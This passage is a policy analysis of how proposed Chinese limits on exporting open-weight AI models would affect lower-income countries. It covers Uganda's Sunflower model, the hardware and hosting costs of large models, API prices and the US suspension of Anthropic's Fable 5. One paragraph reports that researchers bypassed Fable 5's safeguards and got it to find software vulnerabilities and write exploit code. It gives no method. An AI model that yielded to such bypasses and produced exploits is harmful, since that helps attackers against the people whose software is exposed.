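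China's share of downloads also depends on the counting method. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% over the previous year. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of 15.8% for American developers. The periods differ, and the higher figure presumably excludes models from individuals and informal groups, which make up about half of all downloads.

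Poorer countries will often want to adapt a model to their own languages. The Decoder reports that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads developers to improve Chinese models, which then attract more users. Most of this adaptation probably involves models small enough to fine-tune cheaply, so the loop could continue even if Beijing held back the largest ones.

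OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, publishes each model's share of the tokens it handles. These shares are a poor measure of which models people use in lower-income countries. They cover only OpenRouter's customers and leave out models that users run on their own servers. They also count tokens instead of people, so one programmer with a busy coding agent can count for more than thousands of nurses asking short questions.

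### Sunflower in Uganda

The best-documented project in a low-income country is Sunflower, a model that the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI built on Qwen 3. According to *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, by Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, the ministry's permanent secretary unveiled Sunflower in October 2025, and people often call it "the ChatGPT for Uganda". It comes in two versions, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

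Much of the text that Akera, Ouma and colleagues needed to make the model was not online, so they scanned out-of-print books and school materials and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station (*Sunflower*, 2025). They first trained Qwen to predict this text, then to follow instructions and translate. Finally, they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, because earlier versions invented facts and sometimes got stuck repeating themselves.

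The first stage took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips for the larger model and six hours on four chips for the smaller one. That makes 88 chip-hours, or about $350 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. Collecting the data and running earlier experiments must have cost far more, but a small organisation could afford the computing for this stage. Eight H200s don't have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter.

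To test the models, the team generated 100 English sentences on everyday subjects, including medical consultations and farming, and had professionals translate them into 31 Ugandan languages. The translation scores below measure how closely a model's output matches the human translation, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives average results on multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

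| Model | Into English | From English | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, 32 billion | 0.435 | 0.357 | 41.7% |
| Sunflower, 14 billion | 0.419 | 0.366 | 35.6% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 | Not tested |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.308 | 0.237 | Not tested |

In translation, both versions of Sunflower beat DeepSeek's much larger chat model by a wide margin. Most of the difference came from local data. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.192 before Sunbird adapted it and 0.400 afterwards, averaged over both translation directions. In one example, a user asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport. Sunflower listed the steps, while ChatGPT treated it as a question about distances between towns.

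Sunbird designed the translation test itself, and newer American models may now outperform Sunflower, but neither point affects the comparison between Qwen before and after training. Uganda got a much better translation model without using a larger Chinese model, and Sunbird could repeat the work with any good open model of similar size. It had already used an OpenAI speech model to transcribe the radio shows and a Meta translation model to produce extra training text.

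### Other regional models

SEA-LION, a similar project, comes from Singapore, a rich country, but it covers 11 Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, Lao and Khmer, whose speakers mostly live in poorer countries. One version uses Qwen. Akera and colleagues describe another version, with 27 billion parameters, as competitive with much larger models. They also describe Sailor, a family of Qwen-based models for Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao from two Singaporean institutions. Sailor models have between 0.5 billion and 20 billion parameters, so even the largest is 1% of the draft's size limit.

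Some tools need small models because of where people use them. *Artificial intelligence meets agriculture*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, describes Sikia, a tool that records conversations and images on African farms and uses language models to extract what farmers prefer and how their plants are doing. The team already has Swahili models and is working towards a version that runs offline on the user's device. A farmer without an internet connection could not use a model that needs a data centre, whether it was Chinese or American.

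African developers can also train a model from scratch. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) mentions InkubaLM, a South African alternative to Llama and the Chinese models. InkubaLM has only 0.4 billion parameters and covers five African languages. It scored 24.0% on the general knowledge questions, about what guessing would give if each question had four options. Adapting a good foreign model seems to work much better for now.

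### Where small models fall short

Translation suits small models unusually well because local data can make up for their lack of general ability. Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge, where its larger version scored 41.7%, well ahead of the original Qwen's 28.2% but far behind GPT-4o. Volunteers who tested Sunflower found that it sometimes replied in the wrong language and tried to answer questions about things that didn't exist.

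These would be serious faults in a chatbot that advises nurses. The health ministry could reduce them by including the relevant national guidelines with each question. It could also have Sunflower translate the nurse's question into English, send it to a stronger model, and translate the answer back. The ministry could then replace the stronger model without losing its work on local languages. But each translation might introduce a mistake, and a mistranslated drug dose could harm a patient.

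Agents need strong models for a different reason. Suppose the ministry wants an agent to move old patient records into a new system, which takes 50 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes the whole task correctly with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 61%.

At 95% per step, the figure drops to about 8%. Only the more accurate model would be much use for this job, even though the two might seem almost equally good at answering single questions. Real agents can check their work and try again, but a stronger model is usually better at that too.

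Scientists might miss the largest open models most. A university studying drug resistance may want a model that can read hundreds of papers, suggest experiments and write the analysis software. Catherine Thorbecke warned in The Straits Times that losing Chinese models could be "even more devastating" for start-ups and research institutions abroad than for China's own AI industry. Researchers in poor countries are especially exposed because they are less able to pay for alternatives. But few of their universities could run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so many would already be using it on someone else's servers.

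### How small models learn from large ones

A country that runs only small models still benefits from large ones. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published several small versions of Qwen and Llama that it had trained on outputs from its large R1 model. Distillation is one reason small models improve so quickly and a new one can match a large model from a year or two earlier.

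Even if Chinese companies kept the weights of their largest models in China, they could still use those models to train small ones and publish only the small ones. Under the draft, they would not need a licence for this if the small models stayed below the limits and the training used no sensitive data. Foreign developers could also collect answers from the large models online, if the providers' terms allowed it.

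They would lose some precision, however. A developer who has the weights can see the probability that the large model gives to every possible next token, which is much more informative than the single token it picks. Online services often reveal few or none of these probabilities. Foreign developers would also need to pay for every answer, and the provider could cut them off. A team like Sunbird would probably notice little at first, but it would depend more on Chinese companies' decisions about which small models to make.

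### How many months a country would lose

If Beijing blocked only its top releases, the health ministry with a 14-billion-parameter chatbot would not be affected at first. A national research centre that could run the largest open models would be worse off because it would have to use smaller ones.

The estimates from DeepSeek and the UK's AI Security Institute put China's best open models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. Small open models are further behind, and the gap varies widely between tasks. Sunflower translated better than GPT-4o but was well behind it on general knowledge, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4o 17 months earlier.

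Suppose that small open models are 12 to 18 months behind on most of what the research centre does, and that the largest are six months behind. The centre would then lose

12 − 6 = 6 months, or at most 18 − 6 = 12 months.

This probably overstates the loss, because the centre could use a model just below the size limit, provided it was outside the global top ten. It would not have to drop from 2.8 trillion parameters to 14 billion.

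A model in the top ten would not stay there for long. If 20 new models enter the ranking each year, the average stay is 10 ÷ 20 of a year, or six months. With 30 new models a year, it is four months. A developer whose model failed only the ranking test could wait that long and then publish it without a licence, though it might no longer want to publish the model if it had a better one to sell by then.

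For a research centre, six months may be an inconvenience or a serious handicap, depending on how fast its competitors move. A ministry that takes two years to introduce a new system would hardly notice. These estimates are also for strict enforcement. If China's commerce ministry grants automatic licences as promised, the loss could be only a few days.

### How the thresholds will age

The score needed to rank in the top ten rises as models improve, so small general-purpose models are unlikely ever to meet that test. The draft refers to "mainstream" evaluations, which presumably excludes specialised rankings. If officials counted those too, a small Chinese model for medical questions or speech recognition could need a licence because it was among the best of its kind.

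The size limit is fixed, but models are growing. In June, Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers were moving further into very large models, helped by lower costs and keen investors. Moonshot's flagship grew from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later. At that rate, a 500-billion-parameter flagship from another company would pass 2 trillion in about 16 months.

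That matters less to a clinic, which can only run models small enough for its hardware. A 14-billion-parameter model would have to be about 143 times larger to reach the size limit, and a model that large would not run on the clinic's computer.

The computing test could eventually be more of a problem for small models, because a developer can train a model for longer without making it any bigger. With the 36 trillion training tokens reported for the Qwen model behind SEA-LION, a 14-billion-parameter model would need about

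6 × (14 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations,

or 3% of the limit. If developers doubled the computation they spend on models of this size every year, the models would reach the limit in about five years. The commerce ministry would then need to raise the limit, or a developer would need an export licence to publish a model that runs on a laptop.

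## Whether online access can replace downloadable models

For everyday questions, a ministry can use a large Chinese model online without having the weights. But it still benefits when other companies have them, because those companies compete to run the model and can keep offering it if its developer stops. Beijing's defence of the draft relies heavily on online services staying outside the rules. How much that helps depends on whether many companies host a model or only one company in China does.

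### Service and possession compared

The health ministry could use a Chinese model through the developer's API, through another company that has downloaded the weights, or on the ministry's own servers.

| | Developer's API only | Open weights, another company's servers | Open weights, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | One company sets it | Rival hosts compete | Hardware, power and staff |
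| Data | Go to the developer | Go to a host the user chooses | Stay with the user |
| Local languages | Only the training the developer offers | Any training, on rented machines | Any training |
| Poor connectivity | Needs a connection | Needs a connection | Small models work offline |
| Who can end access | The developer or its government | Each host or its government, but only for its own service | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded |

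Rival hosts give the ministry some control over its data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that customers can look for a host that keeps no records of what they send. The nurses' questions would still leave the country, though, and the ministry would have to trust the host's promise. Some customers pay to avoid this. Li (2026) reports in *As K3 Takes Off, a Look at Kimi's Commercial Prospects* that the Chinese company Zhipu earned 74% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' premises. That figure doesn't separate Chinese customers from foreign ones, so it shows demand for local installation but not how much comes from poorer countries.

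Adapting a model to a local language is harder without the weights. Sunflower's developers in Uganda could control every stage of training because they had Qwen's weights. Some companies let customers train closed models online, but they decide which training methods to allow, and customers can't move the resulting model to another provider. The ministry could instead add a glossary to each question. This might correct the model's use of a few hundred medical terms, but it wouldn't teach the model a language it handles poorly.

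Online use can cost more in less widely used languages. Developers build a model's token vocabulary mostly from text in widely used languages, so a sentence in Acholi may take two or three times as many tokens as the same sentence in English. A provider that charges by the token would charge two or three times as much for the same question.

An online chatbot can work over a slow mobile connection, because a question and answer totaling 3,000 tokens take up only about 12 kilobytes. The larger problem is losing the connection altogether. In March 2024, damage to several undersea cables disrupted internet access across West Africa. Clinics on the national network could still have used a model on a server in the capital, but a clinic with no network at all would have needed a model on its own laptop.

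### Running Kimi K3

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters and how many bits it uses to store each one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's technical description, gives 2.8 trillion parameters stored in a four-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights need

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The format also keeps an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, holds only 1.13 terabytes. The ministry would need two such servers, which would leave roughly 0.8 terabytes for the conversations in progress. One newer server could be enough, since eight of Nvidia's B300 chips hold more than 2 terabytes, and Dell lists a machine with B300 chips as compatible with K3.

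Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster but hardly reduces the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters, so the server has to keep all of them ready.

People can run very large models on cheaper machines if they accept slow answers. Willison (2025) quotes the software developer Awni Hannun, who ran an earlier Kimi model with 1 trillion parameters at about 15 tokens per second on two Apple desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. At that speed a 1,000-token answer takes just over a minute, which might suit a researcher working alone but not hundreds of nurses. Kimi K3 would need at least three such computers just to hold its weights.

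At the other extreme, a model with 7 billion parameters stored at four bits each needs only 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B needs 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision and still fits on a good laptop. In August, DeepLearning.AI described it as easily the most capable model that could run on a consumer machine. The model scored 52 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Alibaba's flagship, which is almost 90 times larger, scored 58.

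### When hosting becomes cheaper than an API

Suppose a nurse's question takes 2,000 tokens, including an extract from the national guidelines, and the answer takes 1,000, including the model's reasoning. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so each exchange costs

(2,000 × $3 + 1,000 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.021.

In November the cheapest host for this mix on the marketplace OpenRouter charged $0.276 and $9.60, or about one cent per exchange.

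Running K3 costs much the same whether nurses ask ten questions or ten thousand. Renting 16 H200 chips at an assumed $4 per chip-hour costs about $46,000 for a 30-day month. Buying two servers for $700,000, using them for four years and paying $2,000 a month for electricity would cost the ministry about $17,000 a month. The table shows how many questions a day nurses would have to ask before the ministry's own servers became cheaper.

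| | Compared with Moonshot's API | Compared with the cheapest host |
|---|---|---|
| Renting two servers | 73,000 | 151,000 |
| Buying two servers | 26,000 | 54,000 |

If each nurse asked ten questions a day, the ministry would need 2,600 nurses to justify buying the servers at Moonshot's price, and 5,400 at the cheapest host's price. A national health service could reach those numbers, but a single hospital or university department probably couldn't. The estimates leave out the cost of engineers, cooling and import duties. A backup pair of servers would double the number of questions needed.

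Large hosts have lower costs than the ministry would. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports that each B200 chip handled 3,976 tokens per second while every user received 50 per second. It puts the cost at $0.12 per million tokens for the biggest cloud companies, which implies

3,976 × 3,600 × $0.12 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $1.70 per chip-hour.

The ministry in the example pays more than twice as much to rent an older chip. A host with customers in many time zones can also keep its chips in use all day, while the ministry's servers would be mostly idle once the clinics closed. The $0.12 presumably covers input, much of it reused, as well as output, so it isn't directly comparable with the $15 that Moonshot charges for output alone.

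Competition between hosts therefore weakens the financial case for running a large model locally. A ministry might still run one locally to protect patient records or keep working when international connections fail, but it should expect to pay extra.

### Computing capacity in Africa

Few African institutions could run K3 today. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found large AI data centres in only 32 countries, with hardly any in Africa. Companies have since announced more, so the count is probably out of date, but most African governments would still have to rent capacity abroad or import the servers.

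Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 11 companies that offered hosted access to K3 in October. Most are American, one is Moonshot itself, and none is African.

A single copy of K3 needs only one or two servers, however, so an African cloud company could host it without building a giant data centre. The company would need reliable power and cooling, engineers who know the software, and enough dollars to buy the chips. It could sell to several governments and to local businesses, which would keep the servers busier than one ministry could. Patient records would then go to a company in the region, perhaps in the same country.

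K3's licence could complicate this plan. According to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi Seeks a 30% Share from Microsoft, Amazon and Google*, a company that sells access to K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates had total revenue above $20 million over 12 months. The limit covers all their revenue, so a large African telephone company would exceed it even if its AI business were tiny. The telephone company could instead host DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose licence has no such limit. The condition applies to companies that sell access, so it shouldn't affect a health ministry that runs K3 for its own nurses.

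### Competition between hosts

Companies that sell Kimi K3 are either resellers, which pass each request to Moonshot or another supplier and charge a margin, or hosts, which load the weights onto their own chips. The difference matters to the ministry because a reseller would lose the model as soon as its supplier stopped providing it, but a host could keep running it. Wallstreetcn found that many of the companies selling K3 were hosts. One of them, the American cloud company DigitalOcean, chose its own hardware, adapted its software to the model and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks.

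Open weights let other companies use their own chips to make up for a shortage at Moonshot. Li reports that demand for K3 was so high after its launch in mid-July that Moonshot ran short of computing power and briefly stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Three days later, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through the American host Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

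Lower prices took longer to appear. In August most hosts charged close to Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Wallstreetcn found this odd, since hosts with different costs could set their own prices, but it had no evidence that Moonshot was fixing them. By November OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* (2026) listed 28 offers from 19 hosts, some of which had several speeds and prices. Ten offers still matched Moonshot's price. The others ranged from $9.50 to $22.50 per million output tokens, and several hosts had cut the input price to less than a tenth of Moonshot's.

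Speed and reliability matter to customers as well as price. The host charging $9.60 for output handled 13% of K3's tokens on OpenRouter, while one charging $15 handled 20%. Speed and reliability also vary a good deal between hosts. One offer was available only 90% of the time over the period OpenRouter measured, while many others were available all the time. OpenRouter can automatically send a failed request to another host, which it couldn't do if only one existed.

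In the October comparison, 8.8% of requests to Moonshot's own K3 service failed, compared with none at Amazon and seven other hosts. These figures are a snapshot, and a separate Artificial Analysis page, *Kimi*, shows no failures for Moonshot's K3. But it gives a failure rate of 5.4% for Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro, which would mean a nurse had to repeat about one question in 18.

Hosts also differ in how well they run a model. Artificial Analysis compared each host's accuracy with a reference version and found that most were within three percentage points, but Databricks scored 95%. Databricks accepted only 205,000 tokens of text at a time, while other hosts accepted a million. A ministry that switched hosts would therefore need to repeat at least some of its medical tests, even though the model had the same name.

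Competition between hosts doesn't always reduce the price. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* (2026) lists four hosts for the open version of Alibaba's flagship model, including Alibaba, all charging $2 for input and $6 for output. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) lists the same prices for the version that only Alibaba offers. Alibaba may have set its price so low that rivals could not undercut it.

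### How secure the rival hosts are

A government can still shut down the hosts in its own territory. Online access can end suddenly, as it did when the American government suspended Anthropic's models in June, and an American order against Chinese models could remove most of K3's hosts at once. The ministry could still use Moonshot, and perhaps companies such as Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam. Several governments would have to act together to end access everywhere.

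Developers are also trying to earn more from hosts. Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Reuters reporting cited in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in late August. If a host needs to keep $7 per million tokens to cover its costs and must pass on 30% of its revenue, it has to charge

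$7 ÷ 0.7 = $10,

an increase of 43%. Commercial terms could therefore raise the price of an open model even if the commerce ministry approved every release.

Other developers have added conditions too. Alibaba requires a separate licence from companies that earn more than $50 million a year by selling access to Qwen3.8-Max or coding assistants built on it. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 licence sets the limit at $10 billion and requires a security review instead of a payment, according to Wallstreetcn. Licences like these let a developer keep some of the largest hosts out of the market. Smaller hosts can still operate, as can anyone using DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so no Chinese company can cut off every user of open models.

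The ministry can also protect itself at almost no cost by keeping a copy of the weights. Downloading 1.5 terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 33 hours, and the files fit on one ordinary hard disk. The ministry could keep using the cheapest host and run its own copy only if every host dropped K3. It could then rent servers in a country that still allowed the model and load the weights from the disk. That might take a few weeks and cost far more than the API, but the ministry could keep the model it had already tested with its nurses.

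### If only the Chinese developer offers the model

Alibaba kept its best models closed from late 2025 until August 2026, which gives some idea of how a market with one supplier works. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.7 Max* (2026) shows that Alibaba's cloud handled all the traffic for that model in November, but its price had fallen 41% since May. It launched that month at $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and by November it cost $1.475 and $4.425 on OpenRouter.

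Alibaba was the only company hosting this model, but the model still competed with others, including Alibaba's own newer ones. Competition between models therefore limits what a model's only supplier can charge. Moonshot also lowered its prices from $3 and $15 for K3 to $2 and $10 for its successor, K3.1 Pro.

A ministry that specifically needed K3 would still pay more if there were no rival hosts. At 50,000 questions a day, it would pay Moonshot about $31,500 a month, compared with about $15,000 at the cheapest host. In many countries the difference would cover the salaries of several nurses, though it is small for a national health service.

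The other losses seem more serious. If Moonshot ran short of chips again, the ministry would have to wait or use a different model. If Moonshot's privacy terms changed, the ministry couldn't take its patients' questions to another host. Moonshot could also replace K3 with a newer version that gave different medical advice, and the ministry would have no copy of the version it had approved. Beijing could end the ministry's access by giving an order to Moonshot alone.

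Foreign users already depend on one supplier for short periods. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro online on 23 October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. For about 12 days, anyone who wanted the model had to use Moonshot's service. A slow export licence would lengthen this period.

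An online service sometimes offers more than the downloadable model. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while Alibaba's API also accepts images and video. A clinic that wanted help reading photographs of handwritten records would have to use Alibaba's service or a different model, such as the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, whose downloadable version accepts images. Developers can thus keep some advantages of a closed model without closing it completely, and the draft rules would not prevent this.

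A ministry can prepare for the loss of any provider's online model. Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to list the processes that would fail if a given model became unavailable, and to consider keeping an open-weight model in reserve. For the nurses' chatbot, the ministry could keep Qwen3.8-27B and the national guidelines on a few laptops and test this backup in advance.

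## Whether American models cost more and are harder to get

OpenAI now sells a small model for about what DeepSeek charges, so a health ministry that wants a cheap chatbot no longer needs a Chinese model. The most capable American models still cost several times as much as the leading Chinese ones. China has a clearer advantage in access. In June an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let users download their best models.

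### The price of 200 million tokens a day

Take a national version of the nurses' chatbot that answers about 67,000 questions a day. At 2,000 tokens for each question and 1,000 for each answer, it handles 200 million tokens, of which about 133 million are input and 67 million are output. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a 30-day month would cost

(133.3 × $0.10 + 66.7 × $0.50) × 30 ≈ $1,400.

The table gives the same calculation for other models, at list prices from September to November 2026.

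| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $1,800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $3,600 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | $2 | $6 | $20,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | $2 | $10 | $28,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $28,000 |
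| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | $112,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 | $140,000 |

DeepSeek charges double at peak times, which Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. These are office hours in China, but Zambian clinics would also pay double from 08:00 to noon local time. If half the questions came at peak times, the monthly bill would be $2,700. The ministry could avoid the peak price by using another host. DeepInfra offered the same model at $0.14 and $0.42 during a promotion, which would also make the bill $1,400 a month. At DeepInfra's normal price, it would be $2,000.

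Prices per token don't show which model is cheaper to use, because some models write much more reasoning before they answer. In August, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, from DeepLearning.AI, put the cost of a typical benchmark task at $0.03 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $0.05 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was about equally capable. The developers of both models have since released new models at new prices. According to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and Sol cost half as much as the models they replaced. The cheapest Chinese and American models are now close enough in cost that a ministry should probably choose between them on other grounds.

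This is a recent change. When Semafor called American models more expensive in early July, Willison recorded that GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 for input and $6 for output. At that price, the nurses' chatbot would have cost $16,000 a month. Three weeks later OpenAI cut the price by about 80%. Not every American company went as low. Anthropic's cheapest model at the time cost $1 for input and $5 for output, or $14,000 a month for the same service (Willison, 2026).

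Some of the larger price gaps in news reports come from comparing models of different ability. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Fable 5, at $50, about 14 times as much. But he also judged V4 roughly equal in ability to GPT-5.4, which costs $15 according to OpenAI's *Pricing*, about four times as much as V4 Pro.

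American companies still charge much more for their most capable models. A university studying drug resistance might find Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra worth the money, but few poor countries could afford either for every nurse. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait, such as sorting old records, but the discount doesn't help a nurse who needs an answer immediately.

Chinese competition seems to have helped bring American prices down. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, although OpenAI attributed its cut to greater efficiency. A ministry that uses only American models may therefore benefit from Chinese ones, and could pay more if China blocked their export.

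Meta's promise of "aggressive" pricing for a premium model could add to this pressure. Semafor treated the promise as an attempt to counter China's pitch. A low price would matter little for the nurses' chatbot, because even a free model would save the ministry only $1,400 a month, but it could save a research centre tens of thousands of dollars.

Open weights let developers train a model on their own data, which a low-priced closed model may not allow. OpenAI is closing the service that let customers do this with its models, and new users can no longer join. Sunflower's developers could not have adapted GPT-6 Luna to Ugandan languages as they adapted Qwen.

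### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security holes. A US official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the models, according to *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

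Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and acted within days of the release.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut both models down for everyone.

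Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the company's other models kept working. A health ministry that had switched to Fable 5 on the day it was released would have lost access three days later, but one still using an older Claude model would have been unaffected.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, the order took a useful model from foreigners without depriving hackers of the abilities described in Amazon's report.

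On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that all the organisations were American, so even close allies had to wait. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received an earlier version of Mythos.

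The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It appears to have made the models generally available about two weeks later.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it down. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so officials could test them before a broad release. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad. In early July, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that only some "trusted" American organisations had it.

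Access was much wider by November. Foreign customers could buy Fable 5.2 from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while security teams had to apply to a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2. A health ministry might notice two restrictions described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*: the company sends many biology questions to less capable models, and it normally keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

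The legal basis for the June order remains unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can confidentially notify a single company that it now needs an export licence. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreign national. According to the essay, using a model online is probably not an export, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could reply that a foreign developer who collects enough answers can use them to train a rival model. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

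Washington could quickly try to restrict a model by nationality again. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected governments to explore alternatives, including capable Chinese open models. Z.ai made the same case for itself, posting that leading AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Three weeks later, Reuters named Z.ai among the companies discussing export limits with Beijing.

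### What America offers poorer countries

Some American models are as hard to withdraw as Chinese ones. They include Google's Gemma, Nvidia's open models, and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. American export rules generally exempt software that is already published, so a ministry's copy of Gemma is about as safe from government restrictions as its copy of Qwen.

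A national research centre has less choice than a project like Sunflower, because most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. If Beijing stopped those releases, the centre would lose a source of powerful downloadable models, which the leading American developers have chosen not to provide.

The US government's main counterpart to China's development offer is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how groups of American companies propose packages under the program that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Some groups keep a complete package on offer, while others form for a particular deal. A ministry with few specialists might like to buy everything at once, but it would then depend on American suppliers for much more than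 a model.

Companies could submit proposals for 90 days from 1 April 2026, which left little time to install anything by December. There seems to be no clear public evidence yet that a package is operating in a lower-income country. The best-known American deals have been with rich Gulf states. In November 2025 the US government approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had agreed to security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI.

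Zambia could not make such a pledge, but it would not need 35,000 chips either, since 16 are enough to run Kimi K3. An American proposal that officials withdrew in March would have put purchases of fewer than 1,000 leading Nvidia chips in its least restrictive category. Fudan's researchers expected even those buyers to face detailed checks and perhaps tracking of the chips' location. They were speculating about a rule that never took effect, but small purchases could still involve a lot of paperwork.

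Pax Silica offers poorer countries even less direct help with AI services. The United States launched it in December 2025 with mostly rich partners, such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, and India joined in February 2026. Its main purpose is to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy. A poorer member might gain a mine or a factory from it, but a clinic that needs a chatbot would get more from a cheap API or a free model it can download. For now, American and Chinese companies provide these more reliably than their governments' development programmes.

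### American measures against Chinese AI

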